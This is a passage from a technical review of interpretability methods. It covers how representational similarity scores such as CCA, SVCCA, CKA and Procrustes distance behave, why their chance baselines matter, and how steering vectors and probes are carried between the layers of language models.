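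2. Find the next pair of directions in the same way, requiring their scores to be uncorrelated with the earlier scores from the same table. Continue until one table has no dimensions left.
3. Average the correlations, or their squares.

The canonical correlations are the cosines of principal angles between two subspaces, as in the arithmetic study, but here each vector in the subspaces has one entry for each text. CCA can use any linear combination of coordinates, so multiplying X by an invertible matrix doesn't change the correlations. They therefore don't depend on the angles between directions in activation space or on how much the activations vary along each direction.

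This freedom makes CCA useless when there are too few texts. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, prove this for every score unaffected by invertible linear maps. Suppose X and X′ both have n linearly independent rows, which requires at least n dimensions. Then there is an invertible matrix A with X′ = XA, so X and X′ must have the same similarity to any third table, even if one of them contains random numbers. Gemma has 5,376 dimensions and each SVCCA run used about 1,300 sentences, so plain CCA would have given a perfect score for every language.

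SVCCA (singular vector CCA) reduces this problem by keeping only the leading principal components of each table before running CCA. Said and Shock kept 40 components, averaged the five highest correlations, and subtracted the average they got after shuffling which translation goes with which sentence.

The subtraction lowers the highest possible score. With 40 components and 1,300 sentences, random matrix theory predicts that the five highest correlations between unrelated tables average about 0.30, so five perfect correlations would score about 0.70 after the subtraction. Danish, Swahili, Hausa and Amharic scored 0.69, which is practically the maximum, and Yoruba scored 0.68, so SVCCA couldn't have separated these languages.

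The maximum is also easy to reach, because it takes only five shared patterns out of 40. The 37 templates differ in length and subject, and translation preserves most of those differences. Five patterns that separate the templates could produce a nearly perfect score even if Gemma represented foods and cities completely differently in the two languages.

### CKA and Procrustes distance

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) first compares the texts within each table:

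1. Take the dot product between every pair of rows in X. This gives an n × n table K = XXᵀ, which records how similar each pair of texts is in the first layer or language.
2. Do the same for Y to get L = YYᵀ.
3. Treat K and L as two long vectors and take their cosine.

The result lies between 0 and 1. An equivalent formula shows how it is related to CCA. Let λᵢ be the variance of X along its i-th principal component and uᵢ the texts' scores on that component, scaled to length 1. Let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same for Y. Then

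CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ · vⱼ)² / √(Σλᵢ² × Σμⱼ²)

Without the weights λᵢμⱼ, the sum would equal the sum of the squared canonical correlations. CKA therefore gives high-variance components much more influence than low-variance ones, while CCA weights all components equally.

Kornblith and colleagues argue that these variances are informative, because networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar large principal components and because training depends on the scale of the activations. They tested the scores on ten image classifiers with the same design but different starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer of another, which should be the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% for CCA with the mean correlation, 10.6% for CCA with the mean squared correlation, and at most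 15.1% for SVCCA. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. Linear CKA's advantage is smaller in transformers, where every score they tried did clearly better than guessing.

Procrustes distance looks for the rotation, possibly with a reflection, that brings one table closest to the other:

1. Subtract the means and, in most versions, scale each table to a total squared length of 1.
2. Find the matrix R with RᵀR = I that minimises ‖XR − Y‖², the sum of squared differences over all entries.
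3. Report the minimum, which equals ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖_*, where ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values.

Said and Shock turn this into a similarity by dividing the minimum by ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² and subtracting the result from 1. Their formula has no scaling step, so a language with the same geometry as English but twice the spread would score 0.8. Differences in spread could explain some of the range from 0.50 to 0.79.

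The similarity scores can disagree widely even with only two components. Suppose two layers give each text the same standardised scores on both components, but the components' variances are 9 and 1 in one layer and 1 and 9 in the other. Both canonical correlations are 1, but CKA is (9 + 9)/82 ≈ 0.22 and the Procrustes score is (3 + 3)/10 = 0.6.

| Score | Changes to one table that don't affect the score | What the score therefore ignores |
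|---|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | Coordinates, angles between directions, and variances |
| SVCCA | The same, if the kept components span the same subspace | The same, and whatever lies outside those components |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, and scaling all activations equally | Coordinates, and in practice most low-variance components |
| Procrustes distance | Rotation, and equal scaling if the tables are scaled first | Coordinates |

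All four also ignore a constant offset, because they subtract the means.

### Rotating or deleting a direction

A rotation can turn a concept direction by 90 degrees without changing CKA. Let Y = XR, where R is a rotation, so that RRᵀ = I. Then

YYᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

The two tables of dot products are identical, so CKA is exactly 1. CCA and Procrustes distance also give perfect scores. But if the rotation sends each activation (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) to (−x₂, x₁, x₃, …), a difference in means of (2, 0, 0, …) becomes (0, 2, 0, …), and the cosine between the two is 0. A probe that reads the first coordinate then gets −x₂, which may have nothing to do with the concept.

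Something similar seems to occur in real models. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-Math represents the numbers 1 to 9 in different tasks, such as comparing two numbers or naming the next one. The leading components of one task typically captured less than 20% of the variance in another, so the tasks use mostly separate subspaces. Yet the mean canonical correlation between tasks was 0.80 to 0.90. The study had five sentences per task, so each comparison may rest on only about 45 activations. Unrelated data of that size would have a mean canonical correlation of about 0.5 with, for instance, 15 components on each side.

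The Procrustes comparison has a clearer baseline. After the best rotation and scaling, the remaining mismatch between tasks was about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when the researchers shuffled the numbers. Without this baseline, a mismatch of 0.077 would look small, even though shuffled numbers can produce it.

A high score is also compatible with the concept being absent from one of the layers. Suppose that a researcher deletes one principal component, with variance λ, from every activation. The remaining components match exactly, so the numerator in the formula for CKA is Σλᵢ² − λ². The denominator is the square root of Σλᵢ² × (Σλᵢ² − λ²), which leaves

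CKA = √(1 − λ²/Σλᵢ²)

For one of 100 components with equal variance, this is √0.99 ≈ 0.995. If the concept was present only in that component, a linear probe can no longer detect it.

When the variances are unequal, let s be λ as a share of the total variance. Σλᵢ² is the squared total variance divided by the effective dimension d_eff, so CKA after the deletion is √(1 − s² × d_eff). Parupudi found an effective dimension of 7 in Qwen2.5-7B. At that value, deleting a component with 1% of the variance leaves CKA above 0.999. The Procrustes score, computed after scaling, falls further, to √(1 − s) ≈ 0.995, but that drop would still be easy to miss.

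### Testing the scores against function

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, ran the deletion experiment on BERT. They removed principal components from the last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a sentiment probe on what remained. They called a deletion detectable by a given score if, on that score, the reduced layer was further from the original than was the same layer of a BERT trained from different random weights.

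CKA didn't detect the change until 97% of the components were gone. By then, the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, with chance at 50%. Procrustes distance detected the change once about 85% were gone, when accuracy was 70%. Projection-weighted CCA, which gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the activations, detected it once about 55% were gone, when accuracy was 75%.

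Projection-weighted CCA is this sensitive partly because it gives small components a lot of weight, which also makes it sensitive to noise. By this measure, layer 7 of one BERT was further from layer 7 of another BERT than from any other layer in its own network.

To make the comparison more systematic, the researchers collected groups of networks or layers and took the most accurate one as the reference. They then computed the rank correlation between each member's distance from the reference and the difference between their accuracies.

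| What differs within the group | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and starting weights | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components and starting weights | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random seed in fine-tuning | Inference sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning | Inference sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
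| Seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning | Inference sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes distance is rarely the best score but always close to it, and Ding and colleagues recommend it as a foundation for new measures. In the last two rows, all three scores barely predict how models differ on unfamiliar sentences. The high correlations in the first row are weaker evidence than they seem, because distance and accuracy both change with depth, and that alone can make them correlate.

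The probes in these tests are trained separately on each layer, so they measure whether sentiment can be decoded from that layer. The Gemma study tested whether a probe trained on one layer works in another. Such a probe can fail even when the Procrustes score is high, because the score is computed after rotating one layer's representations to best match the other's.

### Low scores when the concept hasn't changed

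The reverse error occurs when one large component changes and everything else stays the same. Suppose a layer has 100 components with variance 1, including the concept, and one with variance 100. In a second layer the 100 small components are identical, but the large one gives the texts entirely unrelated scores. Only the small components contribute to the numerator, so

CKA = 100 / (100 + 100²) ≈ 0.01

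The concept direction is the same in both layers (cosine similarity of 1), and the probe works equally well in each. The mean canonical correlation is about 0.99, and the Procrustes score is 0.5. In a language model, the large component could well be an outlier dimension.

A few unusual texts can have the same effect. Suppose the activations for 1,000 texts have variance 1 along each of 100 components, so that a typical activation has length 10. Moving 20 of them by 45 units in a new direction lowers the CKA between the old and new tables to about 0.25, although the other 98% haven't changed. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) uses a test of this kind, based on the work of Davari and colleagues, with 2% of the points perturbed. It proposes scores that compare only the order of the similarities, because the number of outliers limits their effect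 on such scores, however far away they lie.

In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) altered networks' activations to change their CKA scores without substantially changing the networks' behaviour. This was easy in many cases, so they advise caution with such scores.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two representations can support the same function while their linear CKA tends to zero. Duplicating features is enough to cause this, because a feature that occurs in many coordinates has more variance and CKA gives it more weight. An appendix to *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations can also lower CKA.

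### The level expected by chance

Unrelated tables don't have a CKA of zero. Each text's dot product with itself is large and positive in both K and L, which makes the two tables similar before any other entry counts. For independent data with the same variances λᵢ, each diagonal entry is about Σλᵢ, and the squares of the other entries average Σλᵢ². With n texts, the expected CKA is therefore approximately

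n(Σλᵢ)² / [n(Σλᵢ)² + n²Σλᵢ²] = d_eff / (n + d_eff)

The bias is about 0.8 for 1,300 sentences and 5,376 dimensions of equal variance, but 0.04 if the effective dimension is 60. It therefore depends on how spread out the variance is as well as on the model's width.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends debiased CKA, which corrects for this bias, usually by leaving out the diagonal and adjusting the centring. According to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), a popular corrected estimator can be arbitrarily small for perfectly aligned representations if researchers record only some of the neurons. This is a serious problem in brain research, but less so in language models, where researchers can record every coordinate.

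Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use shuffling instead, which works for any score. They shuffle the texts in one table many times, recompute the score s each time and take a high percentile τ of the results, usually the 95th. For a score with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

max[(s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0]

This keeps perfect similarity at 1, unlike the subtraction in the Gemma study. Researchers who report only the best-matching pair of layers have to search the shuffled scores for the best match in the same way, as with the grids of cosines in the refusal studies.

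Calibration changed the answer to whether vision and language models grow more alike as they become more capable. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of such models on 1,024 images and captions. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for the share of nearest neighbours that two models have in common. More capable models are therefore more similar in which items they place close together, but there is little evidence that their overall geometry is more similar.

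You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, dispute the conclusion that only local structure converges. For each model, they connect all items with the shortest set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and then count the links that two models share. This count covers the whole dataset but ignores the links' lengths, and after calibration it also rises with capability. The rise flattens once they require the lengths to agree. On this account, CKA gives weak results because it compares numerical similarities, not because it compares distant items. Neither kind of agreement would guarantee that a probe transfers, because a probe depends on the activations' coordinates.

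Shuffling all the texts together is too easy a test when they fall into groups, and Gröger and colleagues note that shuffles of such data need to respect the groups. The Gemma sentences are grouped by template. A full shuffle pairs an English sentence with a translation from another template, so a score above the shuffled level may mean only that the representations in both languages differ between templates. Shuffling the names within each template would test whether the representations of the named things also match. Cui and colleagues took a related approach in 2022 with deconfounded CKA, which uses regression to remove the similarity between two networks that comes from their inputs.

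### Similarity as an average over all possible concepts

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) links these scores to linear decoders. It interprets several of them as the average agreement between decoders trained on the two tables, over many possible things to decode. For CKA the argument is short. Assign each text a random label with mean 0 and variance 1, and call the list of labels z. A very strongly regularised linear decoder trained on X predicts values proportional to Kz, and one trained on Y predicts values proportional to Lz. The average dot product of the two predictions is

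average of zᵀKLz = sum of the diagonal entries of KL

This is the dot product of the tables K and L, so dividing it by their lengths gives CKA. With no regularisation, the same argument gives the sum of the squared canonical correlations.

The average covers every way of labelling the texts, and almost none of these labellings corresponds to a concept anyone cares about. A single concept can disappear without changing the average much, as in the deletion example.

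The derivation also suggests a version for a single concept, in which z holds the concept's real labels, +1 for texts with the concept and −1 for texts without it. If the two groups are equally large, Xᵀz is proportional to the difference in means, so Kz lists the texts' scores along the difference-in-means direction. A researcher can compute these scores in both layers, or for both languages, and correlate them across the texts. Scoring texts that weren't used to estimate the directions prevents the shared labels from inflating the correlation. Like CKA, this correlation is unaffected by rotation, so it tests whether two directions measure the same property of the texts, not whether they point the same way.

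*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines similarity by information rather than geometry. Two representations are similar if neither has any information about the input that the other lacks. Under this definition, a rotated layer is still equivalent to the original, but deleting even a tiny component breaks the equivalence if it held information found nowhere else. This fits the two examples better than CKA does. However, the strict definition also treats layers as equivalent when a nonlinear transformation between them preserves all the information but makes a linear probe useless.

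### Where whole-layer scores are useful

Whole-layer scores need no labels or chosen concept, so they suit questions about networks as a whole. Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to study image classifiers they had deepened by repeating layers. In the version with eight times the original depth, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. The accuracy of classifiers trained on each layer stopped rising before the halfway point of the network, which confirmed that the later layers were redundant.

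Whole-layer similarity scores can also help a researcher decide where to test a direction. A high Procrustes score suggests that a rotation might carry a direction from one layer or language to another, and calculating the score also produces that rotation. In the Gemma results at layer 19, the rank correlation between the Procrustes score and the English probe's accuracy is 0.72 across the twelve languages, compared with 0.50 for SVCCA. Quechua is the main exception. It has the lowest Procrustes score, so a researcher screening languages by that score would rule it out first, yet the probe's accuracy on it is the fifth highest. Without Quechua, the correlation for Procrustes rises to about 0.9.

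The ranking of the two scores did not hold in a comparison between two models. Said and Shock repeated the measurements for five African languages in Aya Expanse 32B, a multilingual model from Cohere, and matched the layers by relative depth. Gemma had higher Procrustes scores at all nine depths, and Aya had higher SVCCA scores. From the middle of the network onwards, the English probe transferred better in Aya, so at those depths only the SVCCA score was higher in the model with better transfer.

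## Steering vectors followed from one layer to later ones

A researcher can follow a steering vector's effect by running the model with and without the vector and subtracting the activations at each later layer. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) did this in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* with vectors that improve mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B.

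The researchers trained these vectors by reinforcement learning instead of computing them by contrasting two groups of texts. They trained a separate vector for each layer, starting from zeros and keeping the rest of the model fixed, and rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. They then tested each vector on six benchmarks. Qwen's average accuracy was 14.3% without a vector. With a vector at a single layer, it was between 35% and 40% for all but three of the 28 layers. Training the whole model gave 43.8%.

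Since steering works about equally well at many layers, an early layer's vector might become similar to a later layer's own vector by the time it reaches that layer. The researchers tested this by measuring the shift it caused at each later layer.

### Two cosines for each shift

Suppose the vector trained at layer i is added there. The shift at a later layer ℓ for token x is

Δ(x) = h(x, with the vector) − h(x, without it)

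where h is the activation at layer ℓ. Sinii and colleagues averaged two cosines over many tokens. The first is between Δ(x) and the average shift, and measures how consistent the shift is from token to token. The second is between Δ(x) and the vector that they trained at layer ℓ itself.

The table gives some of the results for Qwen, whose layers run from 0 to 27. The last column is the second cosine divided by the first. If all the shifts have about the same length, this ratio is the cosine between the average shift and the later layer's own vector.

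| Vector added at | Shift measured at | Cosine with the average shift | Cosine with the later layer's own vector | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | Layer 1 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Layer 0 | Layer 15 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Layer 0 | Layer 25 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Layer 0 | Layer 27 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Layer 14 | Layer 17 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Layer 14 | Layer 22 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
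| Layer 14 | Layer 25 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Layer 14 | Layer 27 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

The researchers describe the shifts as clustered around a common direction because the first cosine stays above about 0.3, but the cluster is loose. If the shifts have equal length, the expected cosine between the shifts of two different tokens is the square of the first cosine. For the layer 0 vector, that is only about 0.10 at layer 25. In Llama, the first cosine for the layer 0 vector falls to 0.24 at layer 11 and rises to 0.57 at the last layer.

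Scatter between tokens doesn't explain the low second cosine, because the ratio corrects for it and is also low. An early vector therefore doesn't turn into the later layer's vector. But two training runs at the same layer may not produce the same vector either, and without the cosine between their vectors, we can't tell how low the ratio really is. If retraining layer 17 with another random seed gave a vector with a cosine of 0.4 to the original, then 0.35 would be almost as high as possible.

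A high cosine also doesn't mean the vectors are effective. The shift from Qwen's layer 23 vector has a cosine of 0.68 with the layer 24 vector, the highest value for any later layer. But these two vectors raised accuracy only to about 21%, apparently because the normalisation at the start of layer 25 limits their effect.

### Similar shifts at the last layer

The shifts become more alike at the end of the network. Sinii and colleagues averaged the shift in Qwen's final activation for each steering layer and compared these averages. The cosine was at least 0.75 for any two layers before the last, but about 0.21 between the last layer's vector and the others. The last layer's vector mostly makes the model start its answer with "To", and adding "To" to the end of each prompt gave about three quarters of the vector's improvement.

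Sinii and colleagues also trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the originals, and neither performed as well. They conclude that steering at different layers relies on different learned mechanisms. This may be true, but the similar final shifts suggest that most of the vectors change the output in much the same way. A more direct test would be to take the average shift that the layer 10 vector causes at layer 20, add it at layer 20 as a steering vector and measure accuracy. If accuracy rose as much as with the layer 10 vector, the average shift would be functionally equivalent to that vector for this task, even if its cosine similarity with the layer 20 vector were low.

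### A later vector added earlier

In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) moved a vector the other way. They studied what Gemma-2-9B does when a passage in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. Sparse autoencoders had already produced about 131,000 vectors for each layer, and the researchers looked for those that made the model follow the passage. One of the most effective was at layer 28.

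They then found the most similar vector in each of the surrounding layers. Both its cosine with the layer 28 vector and its effect on the answers tended to decrease with distance from layer 28. They therefore estimate that the pattern forms and works mainly in layers 26 to 29. But adding the unchanged layer 28 vector at earlier layers had an effect comparable to adding it at layer 28.

The two results are compatible because the autoencoders learn their vectors separately at each layer. An autoencoder for layer 24 may have no close match for the layer 28 vector because that pattern is rare in layer 24's activations. The model can still carry the vector forward if it is added at layer 24. The falling cosine similarity therefore reflects which vectors the layers normally use. The steering test shows that later layers can also use this vector when it is added earlier.

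The cosines also need a baseline that accounts for picking the largest of many. Among 131,000 random directions in Gemma's 3,584 dimensions, the largest cosine with a given vector would be about 0.07, and it would be higher if the vectors favour certain directions.

### Three ways to carry a direction

A researcher comparing direction v at layer ℓ with direction u at layer m has to decide what v should become at layer m. There are three main options, and the last has two versions.

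| Method | Vector to compare with u | Claim that a match supports |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it unchanged | v | Both layers use the same coordinates for the concept |
| Apply a fitted map W | Wv | The directions correspond in how the two layers' activations vary together |
| Run the model with and without the vector | Average shift after adding a·v | The model turns v into u at this strength |
| Multiply by the model's Jacobian J | Jv | The model turns a very small push along v into one along u |

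A map fitted to activations recorded without intervention can't distinguish correlation from causation. Suppose two coordinates at layer ℓ always have equal values, but the model uses only the second to compute the concept at layer m. A standard least-squares fit gives each coordinate half the weight, so it predicts that adding 1 to the first coordinate will raise the concept by 0.5, when the real effect is zero.

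The other two rows follow the model's own computation. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the later activation with respect to the earlier one, so it gives the effect of a very small change. Suppose a layer adds max(0, a − 1) to the second coordinate, where a is the first coordinate. At (0, 0), the Jacobian leaves the direction (1, 0) unchanged, but adding (3, 0) there shifts the later activation by (3, 2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with (1, 0). At (2, 0), the Jacobian turns (1, 0) into (1, 1). The result can therefore depend on the size of the added vector and on the text, which determines the starting activation.

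Researchers often average the Jacobian over many texts. The Jacobian lens uses such an average to translate an activation at any layer into the words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that this lens comes from the model's derivatives, unlike earlier lenses that researchers fitted to an objective. When the lens fails to carry information forward, the failure may therefore reflect something about the network.

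Calculating the whole matrix J one row at a time would take a lot of compute. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) estimates it by choosing a random vector c at the final layer and running the derivative calculation backwards, which gives Jᵀc at every earlier layer at once. Averaging the product (Jᵀc)cᵀ over many random vectors gives an estimate of Jᵀ. Carrying a single direction v forward requires only the product Jv, not the full matrix.

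An average can hide large differences between texts. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) distinguishes directions that change the same way in every context from those that don't. If a push along v becomes (1, 1) in half the texts and (1, −1) in the other half, the average is (1, 0), which occurs in none of them. The first cosine in the reasoning study detects this problem because it compares individual shifts with their average, and in this example it would be 0.71.

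*J-CoT* (2026) uses the vocabulary to convert whole activations from one layer to another. At each layer, the Jacobian gives one vector for each word. The method writes an activation as a weighted sum of these vectors, with no negative weights, then applies the same weights to another layer's vectors. This preserves the words that the activation promotes, but loses anything that the word vectors don't capture.

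### Maps fitted between layers

Belrose and colleagues introduced an earlier fitted map, the tuned lens, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). For each layer, it fits a matrix and an offset that convert the layer's activations into the form the final layer uses, so the model's output step can turn them into predictions.

The researchers also applied the map for one layer to activations from another. In the largest Pythia model, predictions usually became only slightly worse when the layers were close together, which suggests that the coordinates change gradually. Predictions worsened more when the researchers fitted the map on a layer with outlier dimensions and applied it to a layer without them than when they did the reverse.

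*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) uses tuned lenses to make different layers more comparable before training one sparse autoencoder on all of them, and inverts the maps afterwards. In the same way, a researcher could carry a displacement from layer ℓ to layer m by applying the lens for ℓ and then the inverse of the lens for m. If A_ℓ and A_m are the two matrices, the result is

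A_m⁻¹ A_ℓ v

The inverse of the second lens magnifies whatever that lens shrinks, so it can magnify noise. A crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on several layers together, needs no inverse because it learns a separate vector for each feature at each layer.

*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) uses a more restricted map, the rotation that brings one layer's activations closest to another's. It fits this rotation on a sample of the training data, then applies it to validation data. The paper treats the remaining change as the model's non-linear reasoning steps, but this change could also include stretching along some coordinates, which is linear.

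### How a fitted map can match unrelated vectors

A rotation can carry any vector onto any other of the same length. If u and v have length 1 and w is their difference u − v scaled to length 1, then the matrix

R = I − 2wwᵀ

turns u into v. This R is a reflection, which Procrustes analysis usually allows, and a second reflection that leaves v in place would turn it into a pure rotation. Finding a rotation that aligns two concept directions is therefore no evidence that they are related.

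Using more vectors helps only if there are enough of them, because a rotation can closely align a small set of vectors even when they are unrelated. For unrelated random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the best rotation gives an average cosine of about 0.99 with 100 pairs, 0.75 with 4,096 pairs and 0.27 with 40,960 pairs. A general 4,096 by 4,096 map is more flexible, with 16.8 million parameters, about twice as many as a rotation. It can map up to 4,096 linearly independent activations exactly onto any targets.

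Testing an unrestricted map between layers on the same examples used to fit it doesn't show whether the layers share a concept direction. Suppose a researcher estimates a sentiment direction at two layers from 1,000 reviews, fits the map on those reviews, and checks whether it sends the earlier direction to the later one. Because the map reproduces all 1,000 later activations, it also reproduces the means for positive and negative reviews and the difference between them. The cosine similarity between the mapped and later directions is exactly 1, even if the layers have nothing in common.

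Common remedies are to penalise large weights or to keep the map close to the identity, but they don't always work. *LatentLens* (2026) tried tuned lenses on the tokens that represent parts of an image in language models with an image encoder. Each map started as the identity, and training penalised changes from it. In one model, the maps made more of the early layers' tokens interpretable, but the share of interpretable tokens fell by 31 to 44 percentage points in layers 24 to 31. Overfitting is one possible cause, because the 1.15 million training tokens came from only 2,000 images. Another is that training rewarded the maps for matching the model's final output rather than for making tokens interpretable.

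Another remedy is to restrict the form of the map. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) transfers sentiment steering vectors between fine-tuned versions of one model by reordering coordinates and flipping their signs, which leaves no continuous weights to fit.

### A test on held-out concepts and texts

A useful test asks whether one map works for concepts and texts that played no part in fitting it:

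1. Divide the concepts into a fitting group and a test group, keeping close relatives together. A map fitted on happiness shouldn't be tested on joy.
2. Fit the map on activations from texts for the first group, or from ordinary text. Choose any penalty using these texts only.
3. For each test concept, estimate the direction at the earlier layer from one set of new texts and at the later layer from another, so that they don't share sampling errors.
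4. Carry the earlier direction through the map and take its cosine with the later one. For a claim about readouts or function, also use the carried direction to classify or steer at the later layer.
5. Repeat everything with a map fitted to shuffled pairs, in which each text's earlier activation goes with another text's later activation.

The shuffled map has the same flexibility and penalty as the original and is fitted to activations with the same uneven spread. Shuffling removes only the correspondence between texts. As with whole-layer scores, the researcher should shuffle within groups if the texts share templates or topics.

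The unchanged vector is also a necessary comparison, since a fitted map that does no better adds nothing. The split-half agreement of the later direction limits how high the cosine can go. Applying the map to directions for unrelated concepts would show whether it sends every vector to the same few directions.

### A rotation fitted on 6,000 words

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, ran most of this test between different models. Each word in a model's vocabulary has a Jacobian vector at a chosen layer, which is the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. Murphy and Brostow used 6,000 words to fit one map for each of 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families, then applied each map to 300 other words that shared no stems with the first group.

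For each test word, they carried the first model's vector into the second model and steered with it. Steering towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely than "carburetor", so they measured the changes for 2,499 other words. They then calculated the rank correlation between these changes and those caused by the second model's own vector for the word.

| Map | Layers about halfway through | Late layers |
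|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| General linear map with a penalty | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation fitted to shuffled pairs | 0 or below | 0 or below |

The rotation therefore transfers most of what a linear map can, and chance can't explain the result. Stretching the space using only each model's own covariance brought the rotation to 0.84 and 0.77, so almost all of the general map's advantage comes from rescaling.

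The shuffled baseline also shows why held-out words matter. A similarity score computed after finding the best rotation was 0.77 in late layers for correctly paired words, but still 0.40 for shuffled ones. Someone relying on this score alone could mistake 0.40 for a moderate relationship.

These maps connect different models, but the same procedure would work between layers of one model. The test mainly measures function, since it compares effects on the output. Even when the correlation is high, the effect can be weaker. The rotated vectors had only 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors when they were mapped between language models and image classifiers trained without text.

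### Displacements, readouts and changes of coordinates

Steering vectors and probes follow different rules when carried from one layer to another, and Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that many studies ignore this difference. They consider a change of coordinates that turns every activation h into Ah, where A is an invertible matrix. The rules for alignment maps then turn a steering vector v into Av and a probe w into A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A.

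For example, suppose the displacement v and the probe w are both (1, 1), and A triples the first coordinate. Then v becomes (3, 1) and w becomes (1/3, 1). The probe's response to the displacement is still 2, but the change of coordinates alone has lowered the cosine between v and w from 1 to 0.6.

Yao and colleagues prove that no rule for turning every probe into a matching displacement remains valid under all such changes, except the rule that assigns zero to every probe. Many different matrices leave a given probe unchanged, so a displacement that depended only on the probe would have to stay unchanged under them too. But for any nonzero displacement, at least one of these matrices changes it. A researcher therefore has to fix an inner product before comparing a probe with a steering vector.

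The "group action" in the title is a set of allowed coordinate changes, together with a rule for how each kind of object changes under them. Yao and colleagues want researchers who make a claim about representations to specify this set, the object, the procedure that produced it and the property they claim it has. They also classify common measures by the largest set of coordinate changes that leaves each measure's value the same.

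| Allowed changes | Measures that stay the same |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map and any offset | Span and exact rank of the centred activations, whether one subspace contains another, dimension of their intersection, CCA |
| Rotations, equal scaling and offsets | Cosine between directions, principal angles, Grassmann distance, linear CKA, effective dimension, nearest neighbours |
| Rotations and offsets | Lengths and distances, strength of a steering vector, unscaled Procrustes distance, an autoencoder's reconstruction error |

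For cosine and principal angles, unlike CKA and CCA, the same change must apply to both objects.

The architecture also limits which geometric measurements can tell us about the model's function. An attention head, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, takes the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves every dot product the same, so the model does exactly what it did before, but the cosine between two keys can change. Current models encode token positions in these vectors, which restricts the possible matrices, but Yao and colleagues show that cosines can still change.

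Yao and colleagues accept that the angles measured in a trained model describe that one set of weights. They argue that researchers who want to generalise have to show that the angles are stable across training runs.

### Do skip connections give all layers the same coordinates?

Yao and colleagues apply the same argument to depth. Two layers may both have 4,096 coordinates, but that doesn't justify using a direction from one unchanged in the other. The usual reply is that the residual stream connects them, and *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) argues that directions at different depths are comparable because the stream is additive. It compares four steering vectors in Gemma-3 12B, one for each kind of cue in the prompt. Three of them have pairwise cosines of 0.49 to 0.82, although they come from layers as far apart as 12 and 41.

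The reply is right that the cosine is well defined. A skip connection copies each layer's activation into the next layer, which then adds to it. If we describe layer 10 in new coordinates, the copied part of layer 11 is in those coordinates too, and so is everything after it. The same change of coordinates must therefore apply to every layer, unless we insert an extra matrix into the skip connection, in which case the model is no longer a standard transformer. Murphy and Brostow show that the usual normalisation then permits only rotations and equal scaling of all coordinates, apart from an offset that doesn't affect their vectors. Both directions rotate together, so their cosine doesn't change. This is the link between layers that Yao and colleagues ask for, although it wouldn't help with queries and keys.

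A vector's meaning can change from one layer to another even when the layers share coordinates. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) converted Gemma-2-2B's activations into words at each layer, using the same word vectors throughout. In layers 0 to 6, the result mostly matched the current token, and in layers 21 to 26 it matched the next one. The layers in between gave no meaningful match to either. So in an early layer, a vector for "musical" can indicate that the model is reading that word, and in a late layer, that it is about to write it.

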